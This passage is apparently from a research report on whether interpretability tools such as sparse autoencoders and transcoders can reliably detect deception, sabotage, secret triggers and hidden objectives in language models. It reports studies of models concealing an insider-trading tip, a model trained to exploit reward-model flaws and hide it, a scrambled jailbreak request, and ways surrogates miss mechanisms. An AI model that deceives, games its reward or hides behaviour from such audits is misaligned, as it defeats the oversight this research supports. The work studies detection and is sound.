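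This works only if the researcher fixes the prediction beforehand. For the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample. A striking graph may therefore be one of many attempts, and a reader needs to know how many there were.

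A researcher can also retrain the surrogate with another seed and look for the same feature. Paulo and Belrose found that many interpretable features do not reappear, particularly in TopK autoencoders, so a failure to recur is only weak evidence against a finding. If a repeated passage in the training text caused the feature, retraining on the same text can produce it again, so the researcher also has to remove duplicates from the text before retraining.

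### A network with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and proposes a similar control, in which researchers keep the network's architecture, replace its learned weights with random numbers, and rerun the whole analysis. The random network has learned nothing, so anything the analysis finds in it comes from the method or the input text.

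To turn this into a test, a researcher chooses a score $T$ for how well the explanation fits and computes it for the original network and for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomised copies with } T \ge T_{\text{original}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 randomised copies scores as high as the original, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, it is 3/21, or about 0.14.

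The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies. The words of a review already carry its sentiment, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to detect it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the trained layers of a small Pythia model did beat randomised ones, but much of the information was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input before the first layer.

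The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders had similar automatic interpretability scores and reconstruction quality.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the interpretable features of randomised networks tend to be simple, such as one for a specific token. A random network could easily yield a feature for the word "lie", but it would be much less likely to yield one that is active on many differently worded lies and inactive on honest text about lying. Heap and colleagues accordingly call for measures of how abstract a feature is, alongside routine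 randomised baselines.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing this test as a low bar, and it is even lower for safety findings. Passing shows that the result depends on training, but a harmless trained network might produce the same result. A better comparison is a trained network that researchers have good reason to think lacks the mechanism, such as a checkpoint from before the suspect stage of training. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate in the odds formula by running the search on many such networks. This would take a lot of compute, because the surrogate is part of the method and a new one must be trained for each network.

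### The concept or its usual wording

A feature can pass both of those checks and still have the wrong label. Texts that share a concept usually share vocabulary too, so a feature that responds to the vocabulary separates them from other texts almost as well as one that responds to the concept, even on fresh inputs.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why sparsity might favour such features. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has a fixed part of size $a$, produced by a recurring word such as "wait", and a variable part of typical size $b$, spread over many directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on active features shrinks each direction by $\lambda/2$ and removes anything smaller than that. With $a = b = 1$, 100 directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, each direction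 shrinks by 0.2, so the fixed part drops from 1 to 0.8. The variable part is typically only 0.1 in each direction, so most of it is removed, and a theorem in the paper shows that at most about 5 per cent of its squared size survives. The model is a simplification, which Ma and colleagues use to motivate their experiments.

Those experiments used the 100 sparse autoencoder features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text made between 45 and 90 per cent of the features significantly more active, although the text still contained no reasoning.

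The remaining features needed a more elaborate test. Ma and colleagues showed another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the texts on which a feature was most active and had it guess what the feature responded to. Gemini then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning. A counterexample counted if the new text pushed the feature above half its maximum activity, or if the paraphrase left it below 5 per cent. All 248 features tested failed. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

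The range of 45 to 90 per cent includes small effects, and each feature was classified by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 per cent of features showed large effects. The second test is also severe, because the adversary had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could fail it. Ma and colleagues do not rule out that a network represents reasoning across many features at once, but they do establish that a feature's ability to separate two sets of texts is poor evidence for its label.

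The same two tests apply to a "deception" feature. It should be inactive on an honest plot summary of a spy novel, even one full of words like "secretly" and "betray", and active when the network tells a lie in bland office prose. A feature that fails may still be a useful warning sign on some texts, but it does not support a claim about deception.

### Changing the original network

All the checks so far concern when a feature is active. To learn what it does, researchers have to change it and see what happens. A large effect is not enough, because pushing a network far enough in almost any direction can disrupt it. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their supposed reasoning features, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent, but these drops do not show that the features represented reasoning. An intervention is informative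 when the surrogate predicts a specific result that would otherwise be surprising.

In the standard example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Their attribution graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct route. To test this, they ran a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original network. The network completed the prompt with "Sacramento", California's capital.

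They also suppressed other groups of features. Without the Dallas features, the network named other state capitals, and without the features for saying a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Suppressing each group had the effect expected from the graph.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses why this test is partly independent of the surrogate. The California direction comes from the transcoder, but the researchers add it to the original network's activations, and that network's later layers produce the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented that part of the computation, its predictions would tend to fail.

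The independence is only partial because the transcoder still supplies the directions, which can mislead, as Olah's toy model shows. Suppose a researcher suppresses the datapoint feature on $p$ by subtracting its contribution, (1, 1, 1), from the original network's output. The output drops to zero, exactly as the transcoder predicts, even though the network has no such feature, because the subtraction removes what the network computed by other means. Changing an input exposes the error. If $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0.8, the transcoder's first output falls to 0.7, while the network's stays at 1. A sound test therefore needs to change what supposedly causes the feature and check that the original network responds, as well as change the feature and check the effect.

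Some measurements seem to confirm a mechanism only because the experiment's design guarantees the result. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. After that layer, the graph's predictions can fail, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the network. Lindsey and colleagues regard the network's final output as the most important evidence because these complications do not affect it.

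A real mechanism can also fail the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 1, switching off A doesn't change the output because B is still 1. A researcher who relied on suppression alone would wrongly dismiss A. But when the input is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, revealing A's role. Large networks have many redundant routes like this, so researchers should try activating a feature as well as suppressing it. Activation carries the opposite risk of wrongly accepting a mechanism, because it can drive a route that the network would not have used by itself.

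Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about how to label the feature. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in English and another copy rebuilds the activation from the description. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second can be false without lowering the reconstruction score. Feature labels have the same weakness when researchers judge them only by how well they predict the feature's activity.

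Interventions do better because they test what a state does, but they distinguish only between descriptions that predict different effects. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Anthropic researchers edited such a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed when they steered it accordingly. The state clearly influenced the choices, but it could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, because all three would have responded to the steering in the same way.

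### Looking for the behaviour itself

An intervention puts the network into a state that it might never reach otherwise. The last check is to run the network without intervening, on inputs that should trigger the mechanism and closely matched inputs that should not, and compare its behaviour. If the harmful behaviour appears only under intervention, researchers have shown that someone can cause it, which is a weaker claim than that the network produces it on its own.

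A single transcript can also suggest deception where there was only chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one, partly at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and distinguished the answer a model gives the higher probability from the answer it outputs. In one experiment, a model read an equipment log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Where the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one answer in five was false, including some cases where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Reading the probabilities before sampling avoids this problem, at least when the weights are available.

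Asking the network to explain itself is no substitute for checking the mechanism in the network. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could have contained its own choice. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had fixed a secret choice in advance, they gave that choice about 99.9 per cent of the probability. A model's later report about itself can therefore be accurate, but the report alone is not enough to establish that what it describes existed.

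### What a confirmed finding supports

A finding that survives these checks supports the claim that the mechanism operates in the original network on these inputs. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe their case studies as "existence proofs" that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that the mechanisms are more widespread but do not guarantee it.

Confirming that a mechanism is in the network doesn't show how often it operates. Researchers choose prompts where they expect to find something, so a mechanism that appears on 20 out of 20 such prompts might be common in ordinary use or almost absent from it. The rate can be hard to determine even within one task. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the network may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

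For deception, the evidence must also show that the network favours a misleading answer because it will mislead the reader. A feature labelled "deception" might instead represent stories about liars, somebody else's lie, a dishonest character the network is playing, or statements that are merely false.

Shkolnikov tested for this by changing what the recipient knew. In a scenario that earlier researchers had built for GPT-4, the models played Alpha, an automated trading system that had traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Amy, a manager, then received a report on whether Alpha had been given non-public information before the trade. In one version she already knew about the tip, so a denial could not deceive her, while in the other she did not know. Concealing the tip brought no financial gain in either version, but Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher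 when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

This is better evidence of a deceptive mechanism than a false report alone, because the preference depended on whether the report could mislead. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. Shkolnikov measured only the models' answers, but the same change would also be a good test of a feature. If a supposed deception feature causes the concealment, it should be more active when Amy does not know, and suppressing it should reduce the difference between the two versions.

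Such a result would not settle whether the network has an aim of its own. When Shkolnikov instructed Alpha to maximise returns, concealment of the tip rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen in the version where concealment protected the gains. It also rose, by 3 and 4 points, in the version where concealment would forfeit them. A system that only pursued returns should have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models did not reliably register which outcome was profitable.

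It is even harder to establish where the strategy came from. In this scenario, giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling them how to do so, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even if a model had concealed the tip without any instruction, this would not have shown that the strategy arose within the model, because its training text contains countless examples of people hiding things. Researchers know where a strategy came from when they have planted it themselves. Otherwise, they can confirm that a network conceals information on certain inputs, and that the recipient's ignorance contributes to this, without knowing where the objective came from. Concealment can do harm whatever its origin, as Shkolnikov accepts, but the origin affects the remedy. Rewriting a prompt may remove an objective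 that the prompt supplied, but an objective learned in training may return under other prompts.

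## How a surrogate can miss a mechanism the network has

Researchers judging a clean result have to consider how a search of the surrogate could miss a mechanism the network has. The mechanism may be too rare to influence the surrogate, or it may lie in the part of the computation that the surrogate fails to reproduce. The surrogate may also reach the same outputs without one of the network's steps, or researchers may have chosen it by a measure that ignores the mechanism. Changing the random seed fixes none of these problems, so repeated searches can all miss the same mechanism.

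### Too rare to affect the score

Suppose a surrogate predicts the same next token as the network on 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the network has a sabotage mechanism that acts on one input in a million. If the surrogate lacks the mechanism entirely, it gets one more input in a million wrong, and its agreement falls from 99.9 to 99.8999 per cent.

Counting disagreements between the surrogate and the network would not reveal the missing mechanism. On a million random inputs, the two disagree about 1,000 times. Chance typically moves that count up or down by about 32, while the missing mechanism adds one. Researchers would need about 4 billion inputs before its contribution (4,000 disagreements) was twice the chance variation (2,000). They could instead read the disagreements one by one, but then they would discover the sabotage from the network's output, without help from the surrogate.

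Rarity also makes the surrogate less likely to learn the mechanism in the first place. Suppose a feature reduces the squared error by $g$ whenever it is active, and the sparsity penalty for activating it is $c$. If it is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs, it improves the average training loss by

$$q\,(g-c).$$

A rare feature is still worth having if $g$ is greater than $c$. But the surrogate has a fixed number of features, and training favours those that give the largest total improvement. To give the same total improvement as a feature active on one input in a thousand, a feature active on one input in a million has to help a thousand times more each time it is active.

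A surrogate can also miss a mechanism if its training data contains too few examples of it. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would have about 16,000 examples in that text, and one active on one token in a billion would have about 16. A secret trigger phrase that never occurs in the text would have none, even if it appeared thousands of times in the network's own training data. Ameisen and colleagues included fine-tuning data as well as general text, which would help with a mechanism that the network learned from that data.

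Even ordinary knowledge can be too rare for a surrogate to capture. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts an earlier result on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough when asked, but a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A search of that autoencoder for one of the other boroughs would have found nothing, even though the model knew it.

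O'Neill and colleagues propose training surrogates on narrower text. They trained sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. These explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose autoencoders of comparable size, and they had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain may come from the uniform format of the questions, which leaves less to learn about layout. Still, the result suggests that an auditor worried about sabotage in code should train a surrogate on code. The approach requires knowing roughly where the mechanism acts, and it won't help find a trigger that the narrower text also lacks.

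### What the surrogate leaves unexplained

Researchers call the part of the activations that a surrogate fails to rebuild its *dark matter*. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether it was random noise or had structure. They tried to predict the error $h - \hat h$ from $h$ with a linear formula, where $h$ is the network's activations and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

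A small example shows why this is informative. Suppose the activations are a sum of three features,

$$h = a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + a_3d_3,$$

whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the autoencoder has learned the first two perfectly and lacks the third, its error is $a_3d_3$. Because $a_3 = d_3\cdot h$, the error equals $d_3(d_3\cdot h)$, which is a linear function of $h$. A feature that the autoencoder never learned therefore leaves an error that a linear formula can predict.

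Engels and colleagues fitted such formulas to 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, the formulas accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error and 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its size. Much of the dark matter therefore looks like ordinary features that the autoencoders could have learned but did not.

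Wider autoencoders reduce this linear part. The nonlinear part, which no linear formula predicts, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. They infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. Putting either part back into the activations restored the network's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part therefore affects the network, and a mechanism could depend on activity that no larger autoencoder of the same kind would capture.

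Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. If a team finds no dangerous mechanism and then trains a wider autoencoder, the error will probably fall everywhere but will still be largest on the same tokens.

Those results concern one layer at a time. When transcoders replace the MLPs in every layer, the errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tested cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model on prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude easy tokens. The largest transcoder they trained for that model, with 10 million features, matched its most likely next token on only about half of these prompts. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, but the harder test may be more relevant, because a decision about whether to deceive someone may not be easy to predict.

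Error nodes hide this gap on a single prompt, but researchers can measure how much the answer depends on them. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured the fraction of the influence on the answer that came from the prompt through features alone, with no error node on the path. It was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features.

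The graph a person reads omits even more, because the full graph is too large to study. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, typically keeping a tenth of all nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. This pruning could remove a mechanism that is in the surrogate but has only a small effect on the chosen prompt.

These averages are least informative about strange inputs, which are the ones attackers write. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for a password-stealing macro, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the transcoder had seen little text like it, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. If the same text had triggered harmful behavior, they could not have traced that either. Researchers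 should therefore record how much of each graph consists of error nodes, and count a prompt like this one as unsearched instead of clean.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the MLPs would leave gaps, because the graphs show only active features and a network can also act by keeping a feature inactive. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the declining features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph. A mechanism that disabled a refusal could be missing for the same reason. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph if they suspect which ones matter, or compare pairs of prompts on which different features are active.

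The surrogate can also miss mechanisms that determine where the network attends, because it copies the network's attention patterns. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended.

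### The same answer with a step missing

A surrogate with no error at all can still omit a step. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons,

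$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second layer has one,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f equals 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, exactly one of g and h equals 1. The second layer subtracts 1 from the total, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

A faithful surrogate would have one feature for each neuron. But in a cross-layer transcoder, first-layer features can also write to the second layer's output, which allows a shortcut. The feature

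$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

equals 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other fifteen. When active, it can supply everything the network computes on that input: e and g in the first layer and i in the second. Twelve such features, one for each input on which any neuron is active, reproduce both layers perfectly without a single second-layer feature.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Active features, one per neuron | Active features, shortcut |
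|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The shortcut needs twelve features in total instead of five, but fewer are active at a time. Training penalises activity, so it favours the shortcut.

The researchers' transcoder learned a more compact version of it. Under enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its features each detected one of the inputs with a true answer, and four others each detected that one of the pairs did not differ. Anyone who read this transcoder would conclude that the network looks up the answer in a single step. But deleting the network's second-layer neuron leaves nothing that computes i. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

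The incentive is the same in larger transcoders. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the feature's concatenated output directions. Sixteen directions of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{16}=4$, so writing to sixteen layers multiplies that length by four instead of sixteen. The penalty also levels off as the length grows, so the extra outputs add even less.

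A search for an intermediate step can fail if the surrogate skips that step. For example, a network might infer from various cues that nobody will check its answer, and then sabotage the task. A cross-layer transcoder could connect the cues directly to the sabotage, so a researcher looking for a feature that represents "nobody will check this" would not find one. A search that started from the harmful output would still find the direct connection, but it would look like a habit of reacting to certain words, and the researcher might miss that the network responds to being unobserved.

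#### Does it happen in language models?

The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows the true steps of their computation. The same researchers trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more active features than later layers, by a factor of more than three, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the traced influence on the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, the influence built up steadily through the network.

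They also compared the ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on a specific prediction. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma completes the phrase with "sell". The graph from the ordinary transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words about selling. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its graph suggested that Gemma had simply memorised the licence, whereas the other graph suggested that Gemma used general grammar with a memorised correction.

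The intervention makes the grammatical account more credible, but the researchers concede that the cross-layer transcoder could be right about this prompt. Also, different teams trained the two surrogates for Gemma, so the difference may not come entirely from their designs.

Critics questioned how much the toy example proves. One wanted to see inputs on which the surrogate and the network give different answers, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The twelve-feature shortcut above fails this way. On the input (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), which is outside the original sixteen, the network computes $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$, while every shortcut feature is 0 and so the surrogate answers 0. The researchers welcomed such a test but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching answers. For example, one program can multiply by repeated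 addition and another by the method taught in school, and both will give the same correct answer for any two numbers.

Whether matching the network's outputs is enough depends on the safety claim. A surrogate that matched the network on every input would be enough to predict what the network will do. It could still lack a particular internal step that the network uses, so researchers searching for that step could miss it.

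Another critic pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function, and that the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how this particular network reaches its answer, and that the training penalty encourages such omissions. Their reply is persuasive for the toy network, but it is less clear how often such omissions happen in language models, because a table of shortcuts grows quickly with the complexity of the task. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the table would need about a million features.

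Shabalin and Piotrowski found some independent evidence, which they call preliminary, in two openly available cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

One possible remedy is to penalise a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but a test of this on Qwen 3 models found little change in how active features were spread across layers. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones. Researchers can also compare the two kinds of transcoder on the same prompt, or block the signal between two layers of the original network and see whether the behaviour persists. If blocking the signal stops the behaviour and the surrogate shows no step between those layers, the surrogate has skipped one.

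### When fidelity measures disagree

The cross-layer design scores better than ordinary transcoders on the usual measures. Ameisen and colleagues found that it matched the network's next token more often and attributed less of the influence to error nodes. A team that chose its surrogate by these scores would therefore choose the design more prone to skipping steps.

Two common measures can also rank surrogates in opposite orders. *Reconstruction error* compares activations, usually as the fraction of their variance that the surrogate fails to explain. *KL divergence* compares predictions. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the replacement model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

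$$\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token.

They can conflict when, for example, an MLP's output has two orthogonal parts, one of size 10 that no later layer uses and one of size 1 that determines the answer. A surrogate that copies only the first part gets the answer wrong, even though it leaves just 1/101 of the output's squared size unexplained, or about 1 per cent. Copying only the second part gives the right answer but leaves 99 per cent unexplained.

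Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this conflict in real models. Their surrogate used the network's own neurons, keeping only the 50 or so most active at each token and setting the rest to zero. This alone worked badly on Gemma 3 4B. With a trained linear correction added to each layer's output, the surrogate had lower KL divergence than transcoders but considerably higher reconstruction error. The same pattern appeared in other models. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the network's behaviour.

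The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such tuning for the transcoders. It is therefore weak evidence that neurons are the better surrogate in general, but it shows that a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other.

A surrogate can score well on either KL divergence or reconstruction error and still miss a dangerous mechanism. KL divergence on ordinary text measures only differences that affect the predictions on that text. If a network always represents whether it is being tested but rarely acts on this, a surrogate can omit the representation with almost no increase in KL divergence. Reconstruction error would increase, but only in proportion to the size of the representation, which may be small.

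Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well transcoders and neurons pick out 1,500 two-word phrases. For about 76 per cent of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, while for the best neuron the figure was close to zero. This suggests that a team that chose neurons for their lower KL divergence would have a harder time finding a mechanism that a secret phrase triggers.

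A third measure is how closely the surrogate matches the original's response to small changes in input. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Olah argues that a perfect match may not be desirable, but a similarity this low means the transcoder can produce outputs close to the MLP's and still respond very differently to small input changes.

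Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of agreement for larger interventions, with the corrections for one prompt in place. One layer after the intervention, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Whichever measure a team uses, a network trained against a surrogate may stop being readable through it.

### A missing circuit in a small model

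In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used high fidelity to defend a clean result. They studied language models that keep a memory of past conversations. These models extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether to add, update or delete stored facts (Manage), and later use them to answer questions (Read). They traced each stage through transcoders in Qwen 3 models of several sizes. They then switched off the ten features that appeared most often in the traces and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell, compared with switching off random features from the same layers.

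In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for Manage, 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read. The Write and Read differences were not distinguishable from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, all three stages had a clear effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can direct memory operations before they have detectable circuits for the content.

The small model's transcoders might have missed those circuits, especially as the models of different sizes used different types of transcoder. Mao and colleagues argue that the quality of the transcoders is ruled out as an explanation because the small model's replacement gave the same most likely token as the original on 98.7 per cent of prompts.

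That figure represents 148 matches out of 150, from 50 prompts per stage with one token compared per prompt. It is much higher than the 50 per cent that Ameisen and colleagues reported, but the tasks are very different. In the Manage stage, for instance, the model only has to choose one of four labels. If the prompts were a random sample of such tasks, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 5 per cent.

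The transcoders did not change the model's answers on these prompts, so gross reconstruction failure is unlikely to explain the missing circuits. The small model may still have the mechanisms, though. Mao and colleagues traced only examples that it had got right, and it extracted about 54 per cent of the facts across the full benchmark, so something in the network must have produced those correct answers.

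One possible location for the mechanism is attention, which the replacement model keeps from the original. If attention heads copy the facts from the conversation, the replacement model will copy them too, so it will agree with the original almost perfectly even though its transcoders contain little of the mechanism. Mao and colleagues allow for this by defining "no detectable signal" as no detectable effect within the MLP pathway they traced. Their result is sound under that definition, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the whole network.

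The mechanism could also be spread over too many features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the measured effect for Write rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when Mao and colleagues switched off a hundred features instead of ten. They report no such comparison for the smallest model. In a separate experiment, that model still extracted 53.6 per cent of the facts after they removed a larger set of features. But the same kind of removal lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's extraction rate by only about four percentage points, even though that model has a clear Write circuit, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the smallest model has one.

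The smallest model's Write stage did have a sizeable effect with A-MEM, a memory system that asks for keywords and tags instead of full sentences. The earlier clean result therefore depended on the task's format as well as on the model.

A surrogate's agreement with the network on 150 prompts would not support a claim that the network has no rarely triggered mechanism. If a secret phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 150 has about a 0.015 per cent chance of containing it. In the other 99.985 per cent of samples, a surrogate that had missed the mechanism would score just as well as one that had captured it. Tracing only correct answers makes this problem worse, though it is a sensible way to study how a model succeeds. If the phrase made the model corrupt its memory, the filter would discard the examples in which the mechanism was active.

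## Measuring how often the search would find a mechanism

Researchers can estimate how often the search would find a mechanism by testing it on networks where they know whether one is present. One group makes copies of the network and trains a harmful behaviour into some of them. A second group then runs the search on every copy without knowing which ones were altered. The share of planted mechanisms they find is an estimate of the sensitivity $s$, and the share of clean copies in which they report a mechanism is an estimate of the false-positive rate $f$.

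Several details affect whether those estimates apply to the search researchers care about. The first group has to confirm that each planted copy misbehaves, or a copy that never learned the behaviour will count as a miss. The clean copies also need some harmless extra training, because otherwise the searchers can score well just by noticing which copies had extra training. Both groups should agree in advance on what counts as a finding. Ideally, the searchers should also train a new surrogate for every copy, though several of the tests below reuse a sparse autoencoder fitted to the network before anyone planted anything in it.

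### What ten out of ten is worth

Suppose the searchers find all ten planted mechanisms. The best single estimate of $s$ is then 100 per cent, but a less sensitive search could have been lucky. If it finds each mechanism independently with probability $s$, it finds all ten with probability $s^{10}$. That is 35 per cent for $s = 0.9$ and still 2.5 per cent for $s = 0.69$. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval leaves out values of $s$ that would produce such a good result less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so here it runs from 69 to 100 per cent. (Someone who cares only about the lower limit can allow 5 per cent on that side, which raises it to 74.)

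If the search finds all $n$ mechanisms, the lower limit on $s$ is $0.025^{1/n}$. The table shows how far a later clean result would lower the probability of a mechanism from a starting value of 5 per cent, if $s$ were at that limit and $f = 0.02$.

| Planted mechanisms, all found | Lower limit for $s$ | A clean result multiplies the odds by | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.53 | 2.7% |
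| 10 | 69% | 0.31 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| 72 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 368 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05% |

The searchers also need to search clean copies, to measure the false-alarm rate $f$. If they raise no false alarm on ten clean copies, $f$ could still be as high as 31 per cent. With $s$ at its lower limit and $f$ at its upper limit, a finding would multiply the odds that a mechanism is present by only about 2.2.

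### What sparse autoencoders added to blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with one planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automatic scorer that guides a model's training. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then gave it to teams to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected the objective.

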